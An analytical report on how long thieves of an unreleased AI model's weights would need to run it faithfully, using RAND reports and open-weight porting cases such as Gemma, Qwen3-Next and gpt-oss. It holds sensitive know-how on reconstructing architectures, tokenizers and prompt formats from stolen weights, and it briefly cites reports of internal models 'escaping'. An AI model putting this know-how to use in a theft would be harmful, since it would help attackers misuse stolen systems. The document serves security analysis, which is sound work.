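# Running a stolen, unreleased AI model without its developer's software

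## What a weight file holds and what else a model needs

A large language model continues text. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Weights are stored in files, which an intruder with access can copy like any others. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, these files take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Later work on this kind of theft builds on that report.

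Weights cannot produce an answer without a good deal of other software, much of which the developer may never publish. Thieves who copy the weights of an unreleased model, one that its developer may use internally but has not offered to the public, may not get that software. Whether replacing it takes them an afternoon or several years affects how well a developer should guard the rest of its code and how long a government has to react after a theft. Informed people disagree widely about how long it would take, partly because they have different thefts in mind.

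### From a request to an answer

The steps are easiest to follow on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Sample code on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish such models, sends Google's Gemma 2 the request "Write me a poem about Machine Learning." The code first loads the model and, separately, the tokenizer, which is the fixed table and rules that turn text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that a model reads and writes.

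On his blog, Jared, a programmer who wrote his own tokenizer for Gemma, gives test cases in which the sentence "Derinkuyu is an underground city." becomes eight numbers, starting with 17361, 961 and 78658. The word "hello" becomes 23391, or 29104 with a space in front of it. The weight file holds a row of learned values for each number, but only the tokenizer's table records which text each row belongs to. Thieves who took the weights without the table would have no record of how to match text to rows.

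A chat service also puts the text of a request into a prompt format before tokenizing it. This format is the layout and special markers that the developer trained the model to expect around instructions, tool results and its own reasoning. The weights contain the model's learned response to those markers, but they don't include a list of the markers or the rules for using them.

The rows of values then pass through the model's layers, of which a large model has dozens. In each layer the software multiplies the values by learned tables of numbers (tensors), mixes in values from earlier tokens, and applies an activation function, a fixed curve that bends the results so that many layers can do more than one could. The sequence of these operations is the architecture. The weight file is most informative about the architecture, because it holds every tensor, and each tensor has a size and usually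 a name. But the file has no tensor for anything that lacks learned numbers, which normally includes the activation function, the order of the operations, the formula that marks each token's position, and the precision to which the chip rounds.

Such gaps can look trivial. Han's *Low Level Technicals of LLMs* (2024) describes two programs that load the same Gemma weights but produce different results, because one uses the exact form of a standard activation function and the other uses an approximation. The approximation was correct because the model had been trained with it. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), from Unsloth, the company Han co-founded, lists more faults of this kind. For instance, one rescaling step should use the stored weight plus one, and it needs higher precision than the steps around it.

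After the last layer, another learned tensor turns the values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software then chooses a token according to settings outside the weights. It can always take the highest-scoring token, or draw at random and favour high scores more or less strongly. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until a marker ends the turn. The tokenizer then turns the token numbers back into words.

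The inference engine is the program that runs this cycle. It loads the weights, schedules requests and produces output. It relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on a particular kind of chip. The weight file doesn't include the engine or the kernels.

That is enough to write a poem, but finding the fault in a large program also calls for a scaffold, or harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. When the model's output contains a command to run a test, the scaffold runs the test, adds the result to the text in the proper format and starts the engine again, perhaps hundreds of times. The software stack consists of the architecture code, inference engine, kernels, tokenizer, settings and scaffolds.

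How much of the stack comes with the weights depends on how the developer saved them. GGUF, a file format for open-weight models, keeps tokenizer data in the same file as the named tensors, and Jared read the tokenizer's entries from there. A commenter under Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on thieves' motives, similarly says that a bare list of numbers would be hard to interpret, while a saved program object might expose much of the architecture. A claim about what thieves can do with "the weights" therefore depends on a storage detail that outsiders usually do not know.

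### What changes when the model is unreleased

The outsiders who repaired Gemma had a lot of information to work from. Google DeepMind had published a technical paper, *Gemma* (2024), and several working programs existed. The account by the person who found the errors, which someone copied into a Hugging Face discussion titled *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, starts by comparing five implementations. Any disagreement between two of them meant that at least one was wrong.

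Even a developer's own material can contain errors. Unsloth suspected a misprint in the Gemma paper's description of the prompt format. *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* (Willison, 2025) reports that Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with one bug in the tokenizer definition and another in the chat template, the file that sets out the prompt format. Outsiders found these errors because they could inspect and test the material.

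Thieves of an unreleased model have no paper or second implementation to check their work against, unless they stole those too, and no public interface whose answers they could compare with their own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that outsiders may partly infer a new model's architecture from published benchmark results, or from its outputs and response times. Those clues are missing for a model used only internally. A wrong setting that makes the model produce gibberish would be obvious, but one that makes it somewhat worse at hard problems might go unnoticed for a long time, because the thieves do not know how good the model should be.

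A released predecessor can supply some of the missing information. Google DeepMind describes Gemma as built from the research and technology behind its closed Gemini models, and a related public model like this would narrow the guesses about a private one but not eliminate them. Jared warns that his tokenization results change between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so even successive models in one family need not share a tokenizer.

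Powerful models do spend time unreleased. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described two incidents that OpenAI had reported within a week, both involving internal models that the public had never had access to. One of those models had already made headlines in May for its mathematics. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth more to a thief than a released one, because a lagging country could use it in its own AI programme.

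### Four thresholds and three starting positions

"Running" a stolen model can mean at least four things:

1. The model runs at all. Prompts go in and connected language comes out.
2. It runs faithfully. Fidelity is how closely a model's behaviour on other software matches its behaviour on the developer's own, including on long inputs and difficult tasks.
3. It runs at a useful cost and speed, so that its owner can afford as many copies as the purpose requires.
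4. It can be trained further. Its owner can change the weights, for example to remove refusals or to fit the model to new tools.

Gemma shows that a model can run without running faithfully. Its paper is dated 21 February 2024, and people had been running the model since then when Unsloth published a list of eight faults on 6 March, after about a week of work and with one correction still under way. The corrections cut the measured error by a factor of 100, mainly on long inputs, so a user who tried only short questions may have had little reason to suspect a problem. Unsloth noticed because of discrepancies in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Poor fidelity therefore also hinders further training, whereas high running costs need not, so thieves could retrain a model that they cannot yet serve cheaply.

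The thresholds that matter depend on what the thieves want. Someone who wants a few dangerous answers can tolerate a slow, expensive model if the answers are right. A state that wants thousands of copies to work on AI research also needs the model to run fast and have good scaffolds.

Thieves also differ in what they start with. If they have only the weights, they have the tensors and whatever else the file format includes. If they also have the code, they can look up the architecture, the tokenizer and many of the settings instead of guessing. They will probably still have to port the software, or rewrite it to run the model in another engine or on other chips, because the developer's engineers wrote it for their own machines. If they have experienced staff as well, they gain tacit knowledge, which is unwritten know-how such as which settings go with which version of a model and which warnings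 are safe to ignore.

### The dispute over stolen weights

RAND's 2024 report is one of the more confident assessments of what an attacker could do with stolen weights. Sella Nevo, its lead author, and his colleagues write that an attacker with the weights faces "only two prerequisites" for abusing the model. One is the compute to run it, which they put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights. They also consider the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

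The argument thus covers both a theft of the weights alone, where the attackers work out the design from them, and a theft that includes the design. Its prerequisites do not include the tokenizer, prompt format or scaffolds. The price is also likely to hold only for a software stack with efficient kernels, so it assumes that the model runs at a useful cost and speed, while the rest of the argument requires only that the model runs.

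Nevo was more guarded in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. He acknowledged that one cannot always fully infer the exact architecture from the weights and that a thief needs some understanding of machine learning, but he called these needs "fairly small potatoes relative to being able to produce the weights yourself". Producing the weights is very expensive: RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A port that occupied ten engineers for six months would cost far less, but it would still delay the thieves by six months.

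Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are blunter in their 2026 RAND report. They write that a frontier model's weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", and that the adversary can run the model, fine-tune it and extract value with no further research and development. Taken literally, this covers nearly all the thresholds at once. In context, they are contrasting weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that help a developer build further models. That contrast is reasonable, because stolen weights are a finished product, unlike a stolen training method.

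If the statement is about time, it fits badly with the report's own categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolds and harnesses among the insights that improve a trained model's output, and they give a new prompt format as an example of an insight that a few sentences can convey. Thieves who have only the weights may have neither. According to a footnote, though, access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them. Both RAND reports rely mainly on experts and published literature (32 interviewees in 2024, 20 participants in 2026), and the experts mainly discussed how to keep thieves out, so the reports are weak evidence on how many weeks a port takes.

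In an essay he labels hastily written, Banerjee says stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". He is discussing what a thief learns about building the next model, rather than about running the stolen one. He too expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets.

In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a user asked whether thieves could duplicate an unreleased frontier model from its weights alone or would end up with an inferior version. One respondent thought that the names and sizes of tensors would reveal a good deal, that a standard activation function could be identified quickly, and that language models are resilient enough that one might at least run with the wrong function. The respondent doubted that brute force could work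 out the whole design.

Another reply estimated the effort at "anywhere between many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many new architectural features the developer had used. Most of that time would go into reinventing algorithms. The writer compared this to Gemma, which took a decent-sized effort to get working *properly* even with a paper and a faulty implementation available. The estimate assumes that the thief has only the named tensors and wants the model to work properly.

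The upper figure is unreliable. The writer gives no calculation for it, and a developer with 5,000 employees would spend only 50,000 person-years in a decade on everything it does. Recovering another developer's exact choices can be harder than making workable ones, but hardly by that much. The lower figure is easier to believe. If a small team needed about a week to find Gemma's faults with documentation and five programs to compare, many person-months seems plausible for a larger, less conventional model with no documentation. A thief with enough staff could finish in fewer calendar months, to the extent that the work can be divided.

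The same writer called the weights-only scenario unrealistic because thieves would likely get important parts of the code as well. The questioner concluded that "steal the weights" must be shorthand for stealing the other necessary pieces too. The forum and RAND therefore have similar views of the likely theft. The theft of weights alone from a developer with an unusual design remains in dispute, and the participants offer only judgement and analogy about it, with no measurement of the delay.

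### How long a lead lasts

Whether a two-month delay is long depends on how long the stolen model would have stayed ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it calculated how long each leading model had held the top score. GPT-4 held it for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it beats the previous top score by any amount, even one within the margin of error. Requiring a statistically significant difference would lengthen several of the leads moderately.

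Seven weeks is a strict measure for a thief, because the model that takes the top place is usually closed, and its developer can monitor how customers use it and refuse them service. For people who want a model under their own control, the better comparison is with the best one they could download. Epoch AI also calculated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026; its earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

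A thief backed by the Chinese state might also be able to use a domestic model instead of stealing one. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Stealing a model before its release gives thieves a longer lead over open-weight models than public rankings suggest, because rankings measure that lead only from release. Suppose thieves copy a model two months before release, and open-weight models match it four months after release. If porting takes one month, the thieves have five months with a model better than any they could download. If porting takes six months, thieves who only wanted to stay ahead gain nothing. Thieves who wanted the model for a particular harmful task can still use it after better models appear, so the value of the six-month delay then depends on what defenders do in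 that time.

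## Custom architectures

How long a port takes depends heavily on how unusual the model's architecture is. RAND claims that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Anyone can check this claim on open-weight models by comparing the weight files with the published designs.

### What one model's tensors show

The configuration file for Gemma 7B, one of Google's first Gemma models, lists the settings a program needs before it can use the weights. A user has posted a copy on Hugging Face. Someone who had only the tensors could infer some of these settings from the tensors' number and size, but other settings don't affect either.

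| Setting | Value in Gemma 7B | What the tensors show |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | The value, because the same group of tensors occurs 28 times |
| Vocabulary | 256,000 tokens | The value, because the token table has a row for each |
| Width (values per token) | 3,072 | The value, because each row has that length |
| Width inside the feed-forward step | 24,576 | The value, from the size of that step's tensors |
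| Attention heads | 16, with 256 values each | Only the product, 4,096 |
| Activation function | Approximate form of GELU, a common curve | Nothing |
| Position encoding | Rotary, with a base of 10,000 | Nothing |
| Constant that prevents division by zero | 0.000001 | Nothing |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | Nothing |

Attention, the step in which a layer mixes in values from earlier tokens, runs in several parallel parts called heads. A tensor with 4,096 outputs fits either 16 heads of 256 values or 32 heads of 128, so its size alone doesn't show which was used. The feed-forward step then processes each token on its own. The vocabulary count can also mislead slightly, because some rows may not stand for real pieces of text. Unsloth's *2x faster Gemma 2 finetuning + 63% less VRAM* (2024) notes that Google had padded the vocabulary of the next Gemma model, most likely to speed up training.

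The configuration file is also incomplete. It names a program, GemmaForCausalLM, and lists its settings, but two details that mattered in Unsloth's repairs are only in the program. The program uses the stored weight plus one in the rescaling step, and it multiplies each token's values by the square root of 3,072 before the first layer. The file also has two entries for the activation function, one exact and one approximate, and only the approximate one is right. Thieves who took the weights and this file, but not the program, would still have had to work out the order of operations.

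Unlike Gemma 7B, many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. One user's description of a converted weight file, *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* on Hugging Face, lists 512 experts for a model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026. Anyone who opens the file can count them. Tensor sizes don't reveal the routing rule, because they stay the same however many experts each token visits and however the model combines their results. Qwen disclosed part of the rule for an earlier model, Qwen3-Next, by including "80B-A3B" in its full name. vLLM (2025), the team behind a widely used inference engine, explains that this means only 3 billion of the 80 billion weights are active for each token.

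Tensor names can help identify layers when tensor sizes don't. The Qwen3.8 file has labels such as "ssm_conv1d" and "per_layer_token_embd", from which a specialist could tell roughly what kind of layer each tensor belongs to. But a developer can name its tensors anything, and the people who chose these labels already knew the design and followed the conventions of llama.cpp, an inference engine that volunteers maintain mainly for ordinary computers.

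### Known designs and new layers

How much these gaps matter depends on how novel the architecture is. If the only unknown in an otherwise ordinary model is the activation function, thieves can choose from the handful that developers use. Most of the settings in the lower half of the table also have few candidates. But if a layer does something that nobody outside the company has described, the thieves have to invent an algorithm that fits the tensors.

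Gated DeltaNet, a kind of layer in Qwen3-Next, is a good illustration. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work for a whole text grows with the square of its length. Gated DeltaNet keeps a memory table of fixed size, S, and updates it at each token t:

S(t) = a · S(t−1) · (I − b·k·kᵀ) + b·v·kᵀ

k is the key under which the layer stores information, v is the information, a sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and b sets how strongly it writes. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The term with the minus sign removes what the memory already held under that key, so the new value replaces the old one instead of being added to it.

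The weight file holds the tensors that compute k, v, a and b from each token's values, but not the formula. A different algorithm, such as a simpler layer that skips the subtraction, could use tensors of exactly the same sizes.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, left a smaller gap of this kind with the sparse attention it introduced in 2025. A component called the lightning indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores, according to vLLM. The weight file includes the indexer's tensors, but their sizes don't depend on how many tokens the model selects.

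Both designs are now public, so a thief could include them among the candidates, and other developers have already adopted them. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka says Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, which come from different companies, follow the same pattern. Most layers use an update in the style of Gated DeltaNet, and every few layers use full attention. Raschka also shows, in *DeepSeek Sparse Attention*, that GLM-5, from yet another developer, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. If the closed developers borrow in the same way, much of a stolen architecture would look familiar. Outsiders can't check this, and a company would have the most reason to keep a layer secret if it gave the company a real advantage.

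### Errors that stop a model and errors that weaken it

Trying candidates works only if a wrong choice is noticeable. Some wrong choices are obvious at once. llama.cpp at first failed to load GLM-5.2, a later model in the GLM series, because it required the indexer's tensors in every layer and the model has them in only some. A matrix with its rows and columns swapped will usually produce nonsense from the start.

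A layer that carries a memory forward can fail later, because the error from each token enters the memory and affects the next token. According to a thread opened by SkyMind in *Qwen/Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, an early llama.cpp version of Qwen3-Next produced text and then broke down completely after 139 tokens. A test with one-line answers would have missed the fault. Volunteers in the thread blamed numerical precision and refused to distribute converted files until someone fixed it.

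Gemma's faults were mostly milder. The square root of 3,072 is 55.4256, but Google's code rounds it to 55.5 when converting it to a 16-bit format, a difference of just over 0.1%. The same format caused a worse problem in Keras, one of the programs that ran Gemma. The format has too few digits for large whole numbers, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192 and the model could not distinguish them. Tests with short prompts would not have revealed this fault because they never reach those positions.

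llama.cpp had a fault of this sort in MiniCPM-V, a model that reads images. The program had reused a scaling factor that belonged to a different component. The model ran, less accurately than it should have, until a contributor corrected the factor to match the official code, as Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2025), an automated summary of the project's activity, records.

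Leaving out the same component can have a mild effect in one model and a serious effect in a larger one. Gemma 2 uses softcapping, a fixed function with no learned numbers that keeps large scores under a limit. Unsloth compared training with and without it in the attention step and the final token scores. In the 9-billion-weight model, leaving it out of attention changed the loss only somewhat. The 27-billion-weight model was "vastly more sensitive" and needed softcapping in both places. An engineer who had tested only the smaller model would have wrongly concluded that the larger one could also do without it in attention, and frontier models are far larger than either.

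Other omissions do little visible harm. DeepSeek's design includes Hadamard transforms, which mix values in a fixed pattern, so the weights contain no tensor for them. The vLLM team removed them from its version and observed no effect on accuracy. llama.cpp omits more when running GLM-5.2. It loads the indexer's tensors but ignores them, and every token attends to all earlier tokens, according to a note in its change log, *model : glm-dsa load DSA indexer tensors as optional*.

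That shortcut is possible because sparse attention is a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation, and the ordinary operation still fits the remaining tensors. Going back to ordinary attention takes more computation on long inputs. Gated DeltaNet has no such shortcut, since no older operation can use its tensors properly. A new part that only saves computation is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a thief than one that replaces a basic operation.

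### How long documented ports took

Gemma is the easiest case because its architecture was a variant of a familiar one, and the difficulty was almost entirely in details such as rounding. Han and Han (2024), the two brothers who made up Unsloth, had no revenue or outside funding, but they had published their own support for Gemma by 26 February 2024, five days after its release. The corrections they listed in March went into at least four separate programs.

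Those details came up again in July with the next model, Gemma 2. The brothers had to supply two fixes to Google's official code, mainly because mixed-precision training, which combines number formats, works somewhat differently on ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) than on Google's own chips. Code that works correctly on its developer's machines can therefore need fixes on other hardware.

Qwen3-Next needed new layers and took far longer to support. vLLM supported it on 11 September 2025, with help from the Qwen team. Nobody had prepared a llama.cpp version in advance, and users asked for one the same week. According to a summary of their discussion in Weekly Project News, they expected it to need new GPU kernels, "likely requiring months of specialized work".

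One volunteer, known as pwilkin, did most of the work, and the finished contribution, llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next*, lists two co-authors. Its log records many false starts. One entry is a question about whether someone had transposed the result of an operation, and another is labelled "BROKEN: chunking". Chunking means processing a long prompt in blocks instead of token by token. It makes Gated DeltaNet much faster, but the program must solve a set of linked equations for each block, and llama.cpp had no operation for this. Part of the difficulty was therefore in computing a known formula efficiently.

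By 19 October, 38 days after release, a user had converted the model and was distributing files that ran on the unfinished version (CNB, *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct GGUF*). The page said that speed and quality should still improve. On 28 November the project accepted a kernel that solves those equations on Nvidia chips. By the next day, 79 days after release, Unsloth had released its own compressed version of the model (LLM Daily, 2025). Unsloth's *Qwen3-Next* (2025) lists improved files from a week later.

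Making the model run fast took longer still. Weekly Project News reported that in early December some operations were running on the CPU because one of llama.cpp's GPU backends did not support them. A faster method for the Gated DeltaNet layers, in Gerganov's *llama : enable chunked fused GDN path* (2026), was not approved until 10 March 2026, six months after the model came out.

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, its first model with sparse attention, on 29 September 2025. vLLM supported it the same day, after work by 22 named people at four organisations. The model's indexer needs its own store of past values, in a different layout from the main one, and vLLM has to handle reading a prompt and writing an answer separately. Even with that many people and DeepSeek's own kernels, the team was still checking accuracy when it announced support.

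llama.cpp's version names three contributors: Szymczyk, Skjæret and Gerganov's *model : support for DeepseekV32ForCausalLM* (2026). The project numbers its contributions in order, and the number of this one places it after early March 2026. A release that included it was out by the end of May. Official support therefore came between five and eight months after the model, although an unofficial version may have worked earlier. The wait probably says as much about the volunteers' circumstances as about the design. vLLM's instructions call for at least eight data-centre GPUs, which few hobbyists can test on.

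The newest case took much less time. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out on 26 August 2026 as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes a new form of sparse attention alongside Gated DeltaNet, and changes to how values pass between layers. Within about three days, a user had published a converted file, *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, with instructions for running it on an unfinished branch of llama.cpp.

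According to another user's page, *Qwen3.8 Flash Next APEX GGUF*, the branch added no new basic operations to the engine, so volunteers could assemble the new architecture from existing parts. That fits the idea that the delay comes mostly from parts nobody has built before. However, the comparison with Qwen3-Next is imperfect because someone from Qwen had been writing a competing version and withdrew it in favour of this one, so the developer's knowledge was readily available. Three days is also only the time it took to get the model running, and neither page establishes that it ran faithfully.

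### From volunteers to a state laboratory

In all of these ports, the engineers knew what every layer was supposed to do and had to rewrite it for another program. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page, *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, provides code for running the model and links to two sets of kernels, one written to be readable. vLLM's team could also compare its scores on two public tests, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, with the expected ones. For Qwen3-Next, specialists in this family of layers reviewed vLLM's kernels and improved their numerical accuracy. Thieves with only the weights of an unreleased model would have none of this help. They would struggle most with the milder errors, whereas the contributor who corrected MiniCPM-V had official code to match.

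In other ways the volunteers were worse placed than a state laboratory. There were few of them, and they had to follow the rules of a shared project. llama.cpp has to work on many kinds of machine, and the Qwen3-Next log records that one piece of code failed on Windows while the alternative failed on a Mac. In a discussion of a later proposal by hauhaut (2025), pwilkin recalled that the project's founder had not wanted kernels written for a single model. A thief could use such a kernel, and would need it to work on only one kind of chip. A laboratory could also assign dozens of engineers, and in China it could hire people who design such layers for a living.

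Thieves could therefore need more or less than 79 days. The figure is most informative about thieves who have the developer's code as well as the weights, because they would also be translating existing code. That code would be complete, but it would be written for the developer's own machines, and nobody would be there to explain it. A well-staffed laboratory should still be faster than three volunteers. I expect it would get a model with one or two unfamiliar layers running in weeks, though making the model run fast could take longer.

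If thieves have only the weights, RAND's claim looks sound for a model built from published parts, since the tensors give its dimensions and the remaining choices are mostly from short lists. Checking those choices without a reference would still take time, and some small errors might remain. None of the cases supports the claim for a model with an unpublished layer, because none involved engineers working out an unknown algorithm from its tensors. Extra staff would also help less with such a layer, because a laboratory can divide a list of candidates among 50 people, but adding people might not produce the missing idea any sooner.

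Outsiders don't know how many custom layers the closed frontier models contain, and that number affects the estimate more than anything we can learn from the volunteers' experience. Any protection these layers give is also fragile. The rule for Gated DeltaNet fits on one line, and an employee who remembered a rule of that length could spare the thieves the search for the algorithm, leaving them only to translate it into code.

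## Tokenizers, prompt formats and undocumented settings

Thieves who implement every layer correctly can still end up with a worse model than the one they stole, because the layers only turn token numbers into scores. If the software passes in the wrong numbers, leaves out a marker, chooses badly among the scores or rounds too coarsely, the model may still write fluent text but be correct less often. Many companies run the same open-weight models on their own software, so there are good measurements of how much these faults reduce fidelity.

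### Obvious and silent faults

A completely wrong tokenizer is obvious, because every number stands for the wrong piece of text and the answers are nonsense. A tokenizer that has the correct table but splits words by slightly different rules is harder to notice. The model then receives real pieces of text in combinations that were rare in its training, which it can probably still process, but with more mistakes.

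Wrong sampling settings usually cause no error message. The two most important settings are temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours high-scoring tokens, and top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated odd benchmark scores reported by users and traced a significant share of them to wrong settings of this kind. Its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering, according to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

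Reduced precision often goes unnoticed too. Companies that serve models often quantize them, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Moonshot checks for the damage with a mathematics test that requires very long answers, because it may not show up in short tests. The same test catches faults in the cache, where the engine keeps its results for earlier tokens. Differences between kernels are even smaller and seldom matter to someone who only wants answers, but they can ruin further training.

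### What a prompt format contains

OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, on a prompt format called harmony. OpenAI tells developers not to use the models without it, because they "will not work correctly". The format has seven special markers and five roles for the source of a message, such as the user or a tool. It also has three output channels that separate the model's private reasoning, tool use and final answer.

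Some of the rules would be hard to guess. A line in the opening message sets how much the model reasons. The software has to delete the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer, but return that reasoning if the model is in the middle of using a tool. It also has to replace the marker that ends an answer with a different one before putting the answer back into the conversation. Tool descriptions use the notation of a particular programming language, with an empty line after each tool.

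OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that serve the models, describes slightly milder consequences of a wrong format. Errors can compound, and at the least the model gets worse at calling tools. Thieves who had the format roughly right might therefore have a model that answers questions well but fails at long tasks.

Someone who stole an unreleased OpenAI model could also use the harmony documents to make a good first guess at its prompt format. OpenAI writes that gpt-oss behaves more like some of its other models than like existing open ones, and that it designed harmony to resemble its public API.

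### The same weights at different companies

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an early comparison of companies serving gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested each company's service 32 times on a 30-problem American mathematics competition. At six of them the median score was 93.3%, or 28 problems. Amazon's service scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, so at least part of that gap came from deliberately trading accuracy for a smaller model.

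Azure's gap was an accident. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of the vLLM engine, which ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Losing four problems out of 30 is a large drop, but the answers would have looked normal, and 24 would have seemed a respectable score to anyone who didn't know that 28 was possible. Microsoft fixed the fault within days of the comparison becoming public, and by 20 August Azure had reached 93.3%. Amazon's service had slipped to 80%, and Willison gives no cause.

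The spread has since narrowed but not disappeared. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each company's service with a reference copy of the model, which it runs itself following the developer's instructions. The index gives equal weight to tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. On the tool-calling test, some services running gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference copy. With GLM-5.2, some companies capped output length so tightly that the model hit the limit while still reasoning, and the worst of them got half the reference score or less on the hard questions. Most services running DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

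By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 companies, whose scores ranged from 78% to 104% of the reference. Ten scored 97% or above. Google and Together AI scored about a fifth below the reference, more than a year after the model came out.

These figures are an imperfect guide to what thieves would lose. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* attributes the differences to quantization, sampling defaults, length limits and the programs that read prompts, among other causes. Companies choose some of these to save money, and thieves who cared about quality could choose differently. But every company on the list had OpenAI's documentation, two working programs from OpenAI and a vLLM version that OpenAI had checked. I think the ten good scores are more informative. With that much help, most competent engineers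 get very close to the original.

### Kimi K2's tool calls

Moonshot AI had a similar problem with Kimi K2, an open-weight model built mainly for tool use. Moonshot's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) acknowledges that the model performed inconsistently across the companies serving it. Moonshot's test sends each company the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from its official service.

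The test has two measures. The first is how far the service agrees with Moonshot's about when to call a tool. If P is the share of the service's tool calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official service's calls that the other service made too, the score is 2PR/(P + R). The second is the share of tool calls that are valid, meaning that they follow the required form. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for 15 November 2025, including these for the version called K2-0905:

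| Service | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (official) | Reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 911 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 544 | 84% |

Groq's row shows why one measure is not enough. Every call was valid, but the model often called tools at different times from the original. Even the official service agreed with its own earlier responses only 84% of the time on average, because the software draws tokens at random, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%.

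vLLM's result had been far worse at first. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of getting 218 valid calls from an early version, when the official service had produced 1,286. He found three faults:

- vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model carried on the user's text instead of replying to it. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only those options that the template openly declares, and it had discarded this one without an error message.
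- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to another data type, and the template printed a line of program code into the prompt.
- The part of vLLM that reads tool calls threw away usable ones if their labels had an unexpected form.

After Moonshot's engineers corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007 and the agreement score was 83.6%, about as high as the official service's agreement with itself. The remaining 318 invalid calls had a different cause. vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer, a component of the official service that prevents the model from calling tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service also renames the labels of old tool calls before the model receives them.

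Both steps are outside the weights and the template, so someone who had copied only the model might not know about them. But they are not hard to reproduce. Moonshot recommends equivalents to other companies, and in its K2-0905 results, five outside companies besides Groq reached at least 99.7% valid calls.

The engineer's first run is the more worrying case for thieves. Of its 248 tool calls, 30 were invalid, and anyone could have counted those. The bigger problem was the roughly 1,000 calls that the model never made, which he could measure only because Moonshot had published its own count. A careful reader of the transcripts would have noticed that something was wrong, but probably not how many calls were missing.

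### Faults that Anthropic missed in its own service

Such faults can occur even when a developer has the whole stack and the people who wrote it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that overlapped in its Claude service in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's service started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September but needed two more weeks to finish the rollout on every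 platform.

A wrong setting introduced on 25 August caused the second fault. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

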